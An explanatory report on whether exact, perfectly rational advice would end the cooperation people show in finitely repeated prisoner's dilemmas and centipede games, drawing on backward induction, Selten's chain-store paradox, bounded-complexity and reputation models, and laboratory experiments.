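# Would perfectly rational advice end cooperation that depends on human bounded rationality?

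## The games, the backward argument and the question

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used the game since the 1950s as a simple model of the conflict between individual and common advantage. When the same two people play it several times and know in advance how many times, the textbook solution is to defect in every round, but most people cooperate in at least some rounds.

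One old explanation for the cooperation is bounded rationality, meaning limits on reasoning, memory, attention or precision that keep a player from finding or playing the strategy that would earn the most. If this is correct, good enough advice could end the cooperation, and two people who both took the advice would earn less than two people who had never heard it.

### One round

The payoffs in the examples come from an experiment in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017). Players earned money in proportion to their points. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

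| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what that player expects the others to do. In this game, defecting is always the best response. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 7 and cooperating earns 5. Against a defector, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could gain 2 points by defecting.

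*Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that players need to know only their own payoffs to conclude that they should defect in a single game. They don't have to judge whether the other player is clever, selfish or paying attention. When the game is repeated, the argument for defecting also requires them to form a view about the other player.

### Ten rounds

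A match is a fixed, known number of rounds against the same partner. Mao and colleagues' experiment used ten. After each round, both players see what the other did. Each player earns 50 points if both cooperate throughout the match and 30 if both defect throughout.

Over ten rounds, defection is no longer the best choice against every strategy your partner might use. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects to the end. Defecting from the start earns you 7 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 34, while cooperating throughout earns you 50. The case for defecting rests instead on *backward induction*, a method of solving a game of known length by working from its last move to its first.

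- **Round 10.** Nothing follows it, so neither player can reward or punish anything. The choice is the single-round choice, and both players defect, whatever happened in the nine rounds before.
- **Round 9.** Cooperating now costs 2 points. It could be worth the price only if it bought cooperation in round 10, but both players will defect in round 10 anyway. Both defect.
- **Round 8.** Rounds 9 and 10 are already settled, so cooperation again buys nothing. Both defect.
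- **Rounds 7 to 1.** The same step, repeated seven times, brings defection to the opening move.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, gave this argument in its general form: for any finite number of rounds, equilibrium play consists of defection in every one. (Some equilibrium strategies do contain cooperative clauses, such as "cooperate in round 6 if the other cooperated in round 5", but against a constant defector the clause never takes effect.)

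Threshold strategies show the same pressure in a way that is closer to how people reason during play. A *threshold strategy* means cooperating as long as the other player does, until a chosen round, then defecting to the end. If both players plan to defect from round 10, each earns 48. A player who guesses this and defects from round 9 instead earns 50 and leaves the partner with 44. A partner who guesses that in turn should defect from round 8. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, described this step, in which the best response to a threshold is a threshold one round earlier, as the building block of backward induction. With these payoffs, each step gains 2 points for whoever takes it first, and the sequence runs down to round 1, where both players collect 30. *Unraveling* is this movement of the first defection to earlier rounds,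 whether players get there by anticipating each other or by experience.

### A four-move centipede

In a centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the pot grow. Rosenthal (1981) introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. The short version below, with players named Rita and Bruce, appeared in *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an Engineering & Science magazine account of experiments at Caltech. This version has two piles, one four times the size of the other. The player who takes gets the large pile, and the other player gets the small one. Each pass doubles both piles.

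| Game ends when | Rita gets | Bruce gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rita takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bruce takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Rita takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bruce takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

The reasoning again starts from the last turn. On turn 4 Bruce gets $3.20 if he takes and $1.60 if he passes, so he takes. Rita can work this out, so on turn 3 she takes $1.60 rather than pass and be left with $0.80. On turn 2 Bruce likewise takes $0.80 rather than pass and get $0.40. Rita therefore gets $0.40 on turn 1 if she takes and $0.20 if she passes, so she takes and the game ends on her first move. Together they get $0.50 out of a possible $8.

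### What the argument takes for granted

The last step of each game requires only that the player prefer more money to less. Earlier steps also require beliefs about the other player. To defect in round 9 of the match on these grounds, you must be confident that your partner will defect in round 10 even if you cooperate now. To defect in round 8, you must be confident that your partner will reason that way about you in round 9. Each earlier round adds another layer of "she believes that I believe", for a total of nine layers by round 1.

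Game theorists usually assume all the layers of knowledge at once. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The backward argument's assumptions hold if it is common knowledge that both players are rational and care only about the stated payoffs.

Several philosophers have worried about what players should think when someone departs from the play that the backward argument predicts. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, the argument still requires each player to be sure that the other will defect in round 10 because rational players do, even though by the same argument a rational player would already have defected nine times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the point to Wlodek Rabinowicz, among others. Some writers go further and call the assumptions self-defeating, since a player who could make the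 other doubt her rationality, by cooperating when a rational player would defect, might earn more than one who always defects.

*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) avoids this difficulty for that game by assuming only that, when play starts, it is common knowledge that both players will choose rationally at the turns they actually reach. The assumption does not cover what they would do at turns they never reach. At the latest turn that play could reach under this assumption, the player to move must end the game, since no later turn is possible. If that turn were not the first, the player who moved just before would have known this and would have earned more by taking the money first. So the latest turn that play could reach is the first one. The proof is sound, but the assumption is strong, because knowledge in Aumann's sense is absolute certainty, and he warned that even a belief held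 with probability 1 is not the same thing. Real players never have that certainty about a stranger, and whether advice could give it to them is an open question.

### What people do, and why the cause matters

Many people cooperate early in a match and defect near the end. On the first day of Mao and colleagues' experiment, more than 80% cooperated in round 1, and cooperation fell sharply in the closing rounds. Centipede players also mostly pass at first. In the four-move games in McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), the first player took on the first move only 7% of the time, according to the economics teaching site EconPort.

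Researchers have proposed four main causes, and an advisor would act on each of them differently.

*Limited reasoning* is the explanation for cooperation in the title question. John Nash offered it in the early 1950s, when he commented on the first experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that people cannot be expected to reason back through a hundred moves. An advisor can do that reasoning for them, so limited reasoning no longer causes a person who takes the advice to cooperate.

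Players also make *errors*, such as hitting the wrong key or losing track of the turn. Advice could prevent these in the player who receives it, but not in the other player. In the Caltech centipede, passing on turn 1 is a good gamble for a flawless Rita if she thinks the chance that Bruce will pass by mistake on turn 2 is greater than one in seven, because she risks 20 cents to reach a turn at which she can take $1.60. Removing her own mistakes therefore doesn't by itself lead her to the textbook play of taking on turn 1.

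*Doubt about the other player* can sustain cooperation even when both players reason perfectly. Kreps and colleagues showed that two rational players can cooperate until near the end of a long match if one thinks there is even a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). Advising one player does not change this doubt. Advising both might reduce it if both know about the advice. That would be a change in what the players believe about each other, separate from any change in how well they reason.

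The remaining candidate is *norms or preferences*. Some people care about fairness or the other player's earnings, or would rather not betray someone who has cooperated for nine rounds. These players understand the game, but the points on the screen don't measure what they want, so an advisor who respected their wishes would have no error to correct.

So good advice could end the same observed cooperation or leave it untouched, depending on the mix of causes. Of the first three causes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it may seem unfortunate that theory traces our ability to cooperate to deficiencies of knowledge or ability, rather than to some extra capacity, as one might have hoped. If the theory is right, advice that supplies the missing knowledge or ability threatens that cooperation.

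### What an advisor might recommend

An *advisor* here is a person or system that recommends moves to one player and aims only to advance that player's goals. Very different recommendations can all count as "perfectly rational advice."

*Equilibrium advice* assumes that the other player is perfectly rational and expects you to be too. It recommends defecting every time in the ten-round match and taking the money on turn 1 in the centipede.

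*Calibrated advice* best responds to how people have been observed to play. The case for it goes back to Rosenthal, who asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on a stranger. If they gambled, the stranger would decide whether both got nothing or the gambler got a million dollars and the stranger got one dollar. A rational stranger would take the dollar, so no one should accept a sure sum of less than a million dollars instead of the gamble. Nearly everyone he asked would accept less, and Rosenthal thought they were right. He argued that a player should assign probabilities to what the other will actually do and work backward from those, as if chance were making the other player's moves. He offered no general method for finding the probabilities and admitted that this left his proposal incomplete. Records of past play could help estimate them.

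Against a partner who cooperates for as long as you do, right through round 10, equilibrium advice earns 34 points, while calibrated advice, which is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, earns 52. Against a partner who defects from the start, the calibrated strategy loses the first round and then defects, earning 28 points, compared with 30 for equilibrium advice. If those were the only two kinds of partner, the cooperative opening would earn more on average whenever the chance of meeting the cooperative kind was above 10%. But calibrated advice still ends in a betrayal, and it is calibrated to people who don't yet have advisors.

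The third possibility is an advisor that serves goals other than money. Suppose a player dislikes betraying a cooperator as much as losing 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 4 to that player and mutual cooperation is worth 5, so the player does best by cooperating with a partner who will cooperate, in round 10 as well as round 1. The advisor still calculates as exactly as before. An *optimiser* is a player who always plays the best response for their own material payoff, with or without an advisor, and would defect at the end.

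The question is whether advisors that compute exact best responses would end the cooperation people now show in games of known length. It has at least two versions, because a player who alone has an advisor faces a different problem from a player in a population where everyone has one and knows that everyone else does.

The report first describes four views on the question: that correct reasoning ends cooperation, that doubt about the other player makes cooperation rational, that people cooperate because they want to, and that an optimising player exploits one who adapts. It then covers the points that divide them: which opponent the advisor should assume, what universal advice would make commonly known, how better reasoners behave, and whether a cooperative population can survive a few optimisers.

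## The view that correct reasoning ends cooperation

On the first of the four views, people cooperate in a match of known length only because they reason imperfectly. For example, they may settle for a nearly optimal result, or follow a rule too simple to take account of the last round. An advisor that computes exact best responses would correct these imperfections and so end the cooperation.

Game theorists have built models in which correct reasoning ends cooperation, and in experiments people tend to defect earlier as they gain experience. But for the view to be right, the backward induction argument must be valid and people must also act on it once they know it. Reinhard Selten, the German economist whose paradox is the usual starting point, expected that they wouldn't.

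### The chain-store paradox

Selten set out the paradox in a working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), and then in a journal article of the same name (1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

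In the last town the chain will share the market, because sharing earns it 2, a price war earns it 0, and there are no later competitors to deter. The last competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened in the other 19 towns. A price war in town 19 therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town back to town 1. All 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40.

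The chain could instead try deterrence, fighting anyone who enters in the first 17 towns and sharing the market in the last three. If the threat keeps the first 17 competitors out, the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter anyway and face a price war, the chain still earns 41, one more than it gets by following the backward argument.

A chain that fights a price war in town 1 is in much the same position as a player who cooperates in round 1. Both give something up now in the hope of better treatment later, and according to the backward argument the hope is baseless. Selten himself drew the connection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He used the word "paradox" for the "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and the way a sensible person would plausibly play. According to Trockel (1986), Selten found it plausible that deterrence would work, but the formal analysis of his own example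 did not support this.

Selten wrote that even well-informed players must be expected to disobey the theory's recommendations. To explain their behaviour, he sketched a theory in which people reach decisions at three levels (routine, imagining how a plan might turn out, and explicit reasoning) and don't always act on the reasoning.

This only partly supports the view. In Selten's account, the behaviour comes from limited rationality but not from ignorance, so an advisor that recited the backward argument would tell a well-informed chain store owner nothing new. The advice would change the outcome only if the owner trusted it over her own sense of how competitors would react to a price war. If she was right about the competitors, taking the advice could leave her 51 points worse off.

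### Settling for almost the best

The economist Roy Radner proposed a more exact account of the slack. In his *epsilon-equilibrium*, as Embrey and colleagues describe it, players settle for a payoff close to the highest available to them, and epsilon is the largest shortfall they will accept. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which epsilon is zero.

A small epsilon can support a lot of cooperation. Suppose both players in the ten-round match plan to cooperate to the end unless the other defects first. Each earns 50. Either player's best alternative is to defect in round 10, which earns 52. If both will overlook a gain of 2 points, neither has a reason to switch, and cooperation in all ten rounds is an epsilon-equilibrium.

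The temptation is still 2 points in a longer match, because a player can be the first to defect only once. Over 100 rounds, that is 2 points out of 502. Full cooperation therefore falls within any fixed tolerance per round, however small, if the match is long enough.

The same idea can also produce cooperation that stops shortly before the end. Suppose players will tolerate a loss of up to half a point per remaining round. They can then cooperate through round 7 and defect from round 8. A player who cooperates in round 7 gives up 2 points with four rounds left, which is exactly half a point per round. In round 8, only three rounds are left, so giving up 2 points would exceed the limit.

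A 2012 experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea offers some evidence for this kind of tolerance. As Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel recount in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the experiment compared eight-round matches with a continuous-time version, in which players could react to each other much faster. Players cooperated far more in continuous time. Friedman and Oprea explained the increase with Radner's concept, arguing that when the other player can retaliate almost at once, defecting first earns very little, so even a slight tolerance protects cooperation.

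A player with an exact calculator has an epsilon of zero, so they take the 2 points in round 10. If the other player has an exact calculator too, cooperation unravels back to round 1, because neither will pass up a gain of 2.

Whether real advice would have this effect depends on why people passed up the 2 points. If finding them took more effort than they were worth, an advisor removes that effort and the tolerance disappears. But a player who had already noticed the 2 points and didn't care has no reason to start caring when an advisor points them out.

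### Strategies too simple to count the rounds

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman models players who try to maximize their payoffs but can use only strategies of limited complexity.

In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states a *finite automaton* needs to play it. A finite automaton is the simplest theoretical model of a computer, with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the other player's last move. Always defecting takes one state. Tit-for-tat takes two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

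An automaton that cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and then defects needs ten states, one for each round. If it returned to an earlier state while the partner was still cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never defect.

Now suppose that both players are limited to eight states and that each plans to cooperate until the other defects. Neither can delay a first defection beyond round 8. Defecting in round 8 earns 48 points and never defecting earns 50, so each player does best by cooperating in every round. Defecting for the first time in round 10 would earn more, but neither player has a strategy that can do it.

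Neyman's theorem covers much larger limits than this. The number of states can be as high as any fixed power of the number of rounds, such as its square or cube, and if the match is long enough, there is still an equilibrium in which the players earn close to what full cooperation would bring. Automata of that size have far more states than they need to count to the last round, but in this equilibrium the players follow a pattern of moves so complicated that remembering it uses up the states they would otherwise count with.

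Cooperation disappears when the limit on a strategy's number of states grows exponentially with the length of the match. Neyman shows that the equilibria are then the same as in the unrestricted game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection in every round. For ten rounds, 1,023 states are enough to carry out any strategy, with one state for each sequence of moves the partner could have made so far. For 100 rounds, the number is about 10 to the power of 30. A computer that stores each of the partner's moves as one bit can represent that many states with 100 bits of memory. Even a very modest computer would therefore remove the limit on which the cooperation in Neyman's result depends.

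A trusted advisor shared by both players could not get them to cooperate if each would accept only advice that was best for them personally. Neyman notes that constant defection is also the only outcome of the unrestricted game in a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither can gain by disobeying.

Cooperation can survive, however, when only one player has perfectly rational advice. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a later and more general version of the theorem, in which only one of the two players needs to have limited complexity. Suppose you have an exact advisor and your partner, who is limited to six states, cooperates until you defect. Your advisor tells you to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns you 52 points and your partner 46. Your partner would like to defect just before you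 do but can't count that far. The latest she can defect is round 6, which would earn her only 44, so she does better by cooperating until you defect.

Neyman's model proves that a limit on complexity can sustain cooperation among players who are otherwise perfectly selfish and exact, but it is much less convincing as an account of the limit people actually have. People in laboratories can count to ten, and in many experiments the computer shows them the history of play. Most of them also learn to cooperate up to a chosen round and then defect, which Neyman's limited players can't do in the simple case.

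### Learning to defect earlier

If weak reasoning keeps people cooperating, they should cooperate less as they come to understand the game. Selten and Rolf Stoecker tested this in 1986. Their participants played 25 ten-round matches, with a new partner each time. According to Embrey and colleagues, both players cooperated until someone defected, and then both defected to the end, in only 17.8% of the first five matches but 95.6% of the last five. The average round in which players meant to defect first also fell, from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25.

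Those averages are less reliable than they look. When a player's partner had already defected, Selten and Stoecker had to infer the player's intention from written comments or stated expectations. The set of players in the average also changed from match to match, so the average could have fallen without any player deciding to defect sooner. Selten and Stoecker didn't claim that cooperation would eventually vanish, and allowed that it might settle at some level.

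In 1993, James Andreoni and John Miller found the opposite trend. People seemed to learn to cooperate as they played more ten-round matches. On average, the first defection came before round 2 in the first match and after round 5 in the last.

Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data to find out why the results disagreed. They identified seven published experiments in which people played a match of known length more than once, and obtained the data from five of them, covering 340 people in 15 sessions. With experience, average cooperation rose in the ten-round matches and fell in matches of two or four rounds. In the eight-round matches, it rose or fell depending on the payoffs.

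They concluded that people were learning two things at once. The first was to use a threshold strategy at all. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Across the five experiments, 52% of players' sequences of moves fitted a threshold strategy in the first match, and 79% did in the last. This kind of learning can raise cooperation even if nobody becomes more willing to cooperate. Someone who has always meant to defect from round 5, but at first sometimes defects in round 2 by mistake, will cooperate more in the early rounds once the mistakes stop.

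Second, as people gained experience, they began to set their thresholds earlier, because the best response to a partner's threshold is a threshold one round earlier.

The two kinds of learning shift the average timing of the first defection in opposite directions, which is how Selten and Stoecker could find it moving earlier while Andreoni and Miller found it moving later. When Embrey and colleagues excluded play that didn't fit threshold strategies, the first defection moved earlier with experience in every treatment.

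This is the best evidence for the view. Experience pushes people toward the backward argument, and an advisor could push them there much faster. Suppose everyone starts by defecting from round 10, and everyone's advisor computes the exact best response to the previous match. They would then defect from round 9 in the second match, round 8 in the third, and round 1 in the tenth. Selten and Stoecker's participants took 12 matches to move by less than two rounds.

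The example oversimplifies, because real partners start defecting in different rounds. Suppose half of your partners defect from round 6 and half from round 10, and you can't tell which kind you have. If you currently defect from round 5, you earn 42 points against either kind. If you wait until round 9, you earn 38 against the first kind and 50 against the second, for an average of 44, so an exact advisor would tell you to cooperate for longer. The best response to a mixed population is therefore not always to defect earlier, at least at first.

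### How much trust cooperation needs

The older experiments left open why people cooperate more in longer matches. A common explanation among researchers was that longer matches require more steps of backward reasoning, which people fail to complete. This would support the view that correct reasoning ends cooperation, since a perfectly rational advisor would complete every step. But cooperation is also worth more in a longer match, because the players can benefit from it over more rounds.

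Embrey and colleagues separated the two explanations with a measure of how much trust cooperation needs. Imagine that you must choose between always defecting and cooperating until your partner defects, and that your partner will do one or the other as well. The measure is the probability of having a cooperative partner at which the two choices pay equally:

l / ((H − 1) + l − g)

Here H is the number of rounds. The gain g is how much more a player gets by defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, and the loss l is how much less a player gets by cooperating rather than defecting against a defector. Both are measured in units of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

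With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points and mutual defection gives 3, so the unit is the difference, 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator gives 7 points instead of 5, a gain of one unit, so g is 1. Cooperating with a defector gives 1 point instead of 3, a loss of one unit, so l is also 1. Over ten rounds the measure is 1 / (9 + 1 − 1), or 1/9.

The totals for the match give the same answer. Cooperating earns 50 points against a cooperative partner and 28 against one who always defects, while always defecting earns 34 and 30. Cooperating can therefore gain you 16 points or lose you 2, so it gives you a higher expected total if you think the chance that your partner is cooperative is greater than one in nine. In a four-round match, that chance would have to be greater than one in three. The extra rounds increase the possible gain, but the possible loss stays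 at 2 points because you can stop cooperating as soon as your partner defects.

(A player who plans to defect in the last round needs slightly less trust, the 10% already worked out for calibrated advice.)

In the five older experiments, this measure accounted for most of the effect of match length on what people did in round 1. But the matches that needed the least trust were mostly also the longest, so the two explanations were hard to separate. Embrey and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with undergraduates at New York University, using matches of four or eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. In both sets, mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection paid 39. In the easy game, defecting on a cooperator paid 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In the hard game, it paid 87 and left the cooperator with 5. Each person played only one of the four combinations, for 20 or 30 matches,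 with a randomly chosen partner in each match.

| Game | Trust needed | Cooperation in round 1, matches 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% |

The hard four-round game is an extreme case. Even if you were certain that your partner would cooperate until you defected, you would earn 204 whether you cooperated throughout or defected from the start. Few people cooperated in this game, and fewer did as time went on.

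Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs in the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game so that cooperating takes exactly the same trust in both, but the backward argument takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game. If people cooperated because the chain of reasoning was long, they should have cooperated more in round 1 of the eight-round game. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, either overall or in the first and last matches.

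That is a serious, though not quite conclusive, problem for the idea that people cooperate because they fail to reason all the way back from the last round. In the later matches, 57% of people cooperated in round 1 of the eight-round game and 45% in the four-round game, a difference in the direction the reasoning explanation predicts. With three sessions of each game, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the effect of trust is much larger and easy to see. Going from four to eight rounds in the easy game cut the trust needed by more than half and nearly doubled round 1 cooperation in the later matches.

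If longer matches lead people to cooperate because the possible gain is large and the risk is small, an exact calculation would also take that gain and risk into account, so an advisor would not remove this cause of cooperation.

### How far the unraveling goes

The results of the easy eight-round game are the most difficult to reconcile with this view. Cooperation did unravel from the end, falling in the last round from 9% in the first 15 matches to 3% in the next 15. Among pairs who got past round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier every ten matches. But cooperation in round 1 rose over the same period, and after 30 matches it held steady at close to 90%.

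Thirty matches may be too few to show the long-run outcome, so Embrey and colleagues built a model of learning. In it, each person starts with beliefs about the strategies that partners use, revises them after every match, and usually picks a strategy that should do well given those beliefs. They fitted the model to each participant separately and simulated 1,000 matches. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round game, it kept declining, but so slowly that more than 80% of simulated players could still be cooperating in round 1 after long experience.

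John Nachbar had seen a similar pattern in computer simulations of competing strategies. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, defectors eventually exploited and wiped out the cooperators, but partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

Simulating 1,000 matches from data on 30 is a large extrapolation. For the eight-round games, the researchers estimated 15 parameters for each person from at most 240 choices, and they accept that cooperation might eventually stop falling at some level above zero. They also checked whether the most cooperative participants were sustaining cooperation among the rest, as could happen in the 1982 reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. Removing those participants from the simulations made cooperation unravel faster, but only to a limited extent.

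Another simulation is stronger evidence against the view. The researchers had the simulated people from the easy eight-round game play with the hard payoffs, keeping their starting beliefs, way of learning and tendency to make mistakes the same. Cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches. These people's reasoning was equally limited in both games, so those limits alone can't explain why cooperation lasted in one and collapsed in the other.

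These results fit Radner's kind of slack better than an inability to reason backward. In the easy eight-round game, the most popular strategies weren't always the best ones, but Embrey and colleagues estimated that people lost little by using them, so people had little reason to look for a better threshold. In the hard game, people lost more from mistakes and corrected them sooner. An exact advisor would correct even mistakes that caused small losses, so some of the cooperation in the easy game probably depends on slack that advice could remove.

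Judging by the same estimates, such an advisor would have told a student in the hard eight-round game to defect from the start, in both the first match and the last. In the easy game, the best strategy in the first match was to cooperate until round 7 or 8 and then defect, and by the last match it was to defect from round 5 or 6. A student who took that advice would have defected earlier than many of the others did, but she would still have cooperated for at least four rounds. The best advice would become "defect from round 1" only after enough of the other players had started defecting earlier, and had done so again each time the rest caught up.

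## The view that doubt about the other player makes cooperation rational

On this view, a player who reasons perfectly can still do best by cooperating if her partner isn't certain that she reasons perfectly. A perfectly rational advisor would take the partner's doubt into account, and in a long match it would recommend cooperating until near the end.

In 1982, Kreps and colleagues worked out this idea for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in what economists call the reputation model. They wanted to know whether rational, self-interested players could cooperate as people do in experiments.

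### A partner who might be committed

Suppose two players, Rose and Colin, are both rational and care only about their own payoffs. But Colin thinks there is a small probability d that Rose can play only tit-for-tat. Nobody doubts that Colin is rational and self-interested.

The model sets the payoff per round at 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. Defecting on a cooperator earns a, and cooperating with a defector earns b. Subtracting 3 from the standard payoffs and dividing by 2 puts them on this scale, with a = 2 and b = −1. The model requires a to be more than 1, b to be less than 0, and a + b to be less than 2, so that the players can't beat mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

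Kreps and colleagues looked for *sequential equilibria*. In these, each player's plan is the best one for the rest of the match from every point play might reach, and players revise their beliefs by the rules of probability wherever those rules apply. Play near the end is so complicated that they didn't write out a full equilibrium. Instead, they proved that every equilibrium has certain features, which together guarantee cooperation in most of a long match.

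### Why a rational player imitates tit-for-tat

The proof starts with the case in which Rose removes the doubt by defecting immediately after Colin has cooperated. A tit-for-tat player would never do that, so Colin now knows that Rose is rational, Rose knows that he knows, and so on without end. The backward argument then applies to the rest of the match, so both players defect in every remaining round and get 0 each time. Rose therefore gets at most 2 units from her defection and nothing afterwards.

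Kreps and colleagues wanted to find out what Rose would get by continuing to cooperate, so they first worked out the least that Colin can expect. Let q be the probability he currently gives to Rose being committed, and n the number of rounds left. Colin can always cooperate until Rose defects and then defect to the end. If she is committed, this earns him 1 unit in each of the n rounds. If she isn't, he loses at most 1 unit, in the round when she first defects. He can therefore expect at least qn − 1.

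If Colin defected in the previous round, a committed Rose would retaliate. A rational Rose would too, because cooperating would reveal that she is rational and defecting gives her a higher payoff anyway. Colin has to go through one round of retaliation before cooperation can resume, so his minimum falls slightly, to q(n − 1) − 2.

Rose can get almost as much as Colin by copying tit-for-tat. When Colin defects on her, she falls 3 units behind him. She then defects until he cooperates again, and regains the 3 units when he does, so she is never more than 3 units behind. Colin also does at least as well against a Rose who copies tit-for-tat perfectly as against whatever a rational Rose is actually planning. Rose can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 5 with n rounds left.

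Now compare her choices after Colin has cooperated. Defecting earns her at most 2 units in total. Cooperating costs her at most 1 unit in this round and leaves n − 1 rounds, from which she can expect at least q(n − 2) − 5. Cooperating is better whenever q(n − 2) − 6 is greater than 2, or in other words whenever more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. While that is true, a rational Rose behaves exactly like a committed one. Colin learns nothing by watching her, so q stays at its starting value, d. For any payoffs that fit the model, the closing phase in which she might stop imitating tit-for-tat lasts at most this many rounds:

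(2a − 4b + 2d) / d

With the standard payoffs, that is 82 rounds if d is 0.1 and 802 rounds if d is 0.01. These numbers don't depend on the length of the match. If the match has 1,000 rounds and Colin thinks there is a 10% chance that Rose is committed, she plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 918.

In some equilibria, Colin might still defect occasionally before the closing phase. But each defection hurts him, and Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't rise with the length of the match. They also show that the players would do better in another equilibrium without the early defections. If we exclude equilibria that can be improved on in this way, both players cooperate as long as more than 83 rounds remain.

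Exact advisors would not change how Rose and Colin play as long as they left the doubt in place, because neither player was making a mistake. Rose's advisor would tell her to imitate tit-for-tat. Colin's would tell him to cooperate because he profits from her pretence too, although he is 90% sure that she is a calculating player who will defect when it suits her. Even a doubt about what the other player knows can be enough to make cooperation rational.

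### The model in a ten-round match

Kreps and colleagues warn that their limit is loose. In their example, Colin is certain that Rose will play tit-for-tat, so there should be no defection before the last round, but their formula allows it in any of the last ten. With the standard payoffs, the limit is 10 rounds even when d is 100%, and longer for any smaller d, so the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round match.

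Doubt can still matter in a match that short. If it exceeds 10%, the threshold already worked out for calibrated advice, there is no equilibrium in which every rational player defects from the start, because one of them could gain by switching to a cooperative opening.

*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) gives equations for a version in which each player thinks the other may be someone who cooperates until the partner defects. With the standard payoffs, and with each player giving this a 10% chance, the equations allow the following equilibrium.

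| Round | Belief that a partner who has always cooperated is committed | Chance that a rational player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 57% |
| 6 | 20% | 75% |
| 7 | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 40% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% |

The last column applies only while nobody has defected. After the first defection, both players defect to the end. From round 4, rational players choose at random, so each further round of cooperation strengthens the belief that the partner is committed. The chances go up and down because each has to leave the partner exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A rational player can expect about 39 points from the match, compared with 30 from mutual defection.

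When the doubt is larger, cooperation can remain certain for longer. It can last through round 6 with a 25% doubt and through round 9 with a 50% doubt. A small doubt can therefore start cooperation in a ten-round match, but it can't reliably keep two rational players cooperating until round 8 or 9. People in experiments often get that far, so it matters how common committed cooperators are and how common people think they are.

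### Raising the chance of a tit-for-tat partner

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the model in an experiment that varied the chance that a player's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Players were split into four groups, and each made 200 choices. The first group played 20 ten-round matches against other people. The second group did the same, but with a 50% chance of facing the computer, and in the third group that chance was 0.1%. Players in the fourth group changed partners after every round, so they couldn't build a reputation.

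Embrey and colleagues report that cooperation was highest in the group with the 50% chance of a computer and lowest among the strangers. The other two groups fell in between and didn't differ significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60% of players in each of the three groups with ten-round matches were cooperating in round 1. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and dropped below 10% in the last round.

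Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputation model predicted behaviour well. Their experiment is good evidence that people cooperate more when they are more likely to meet a committed cooperator, but weaker evidence that they are pretending to be one. Someone who had never thought about her own reputation would also cooperate more if half her partners might be machines that repay cooperation, because the best response to such a machine is to cooperate through round 9.

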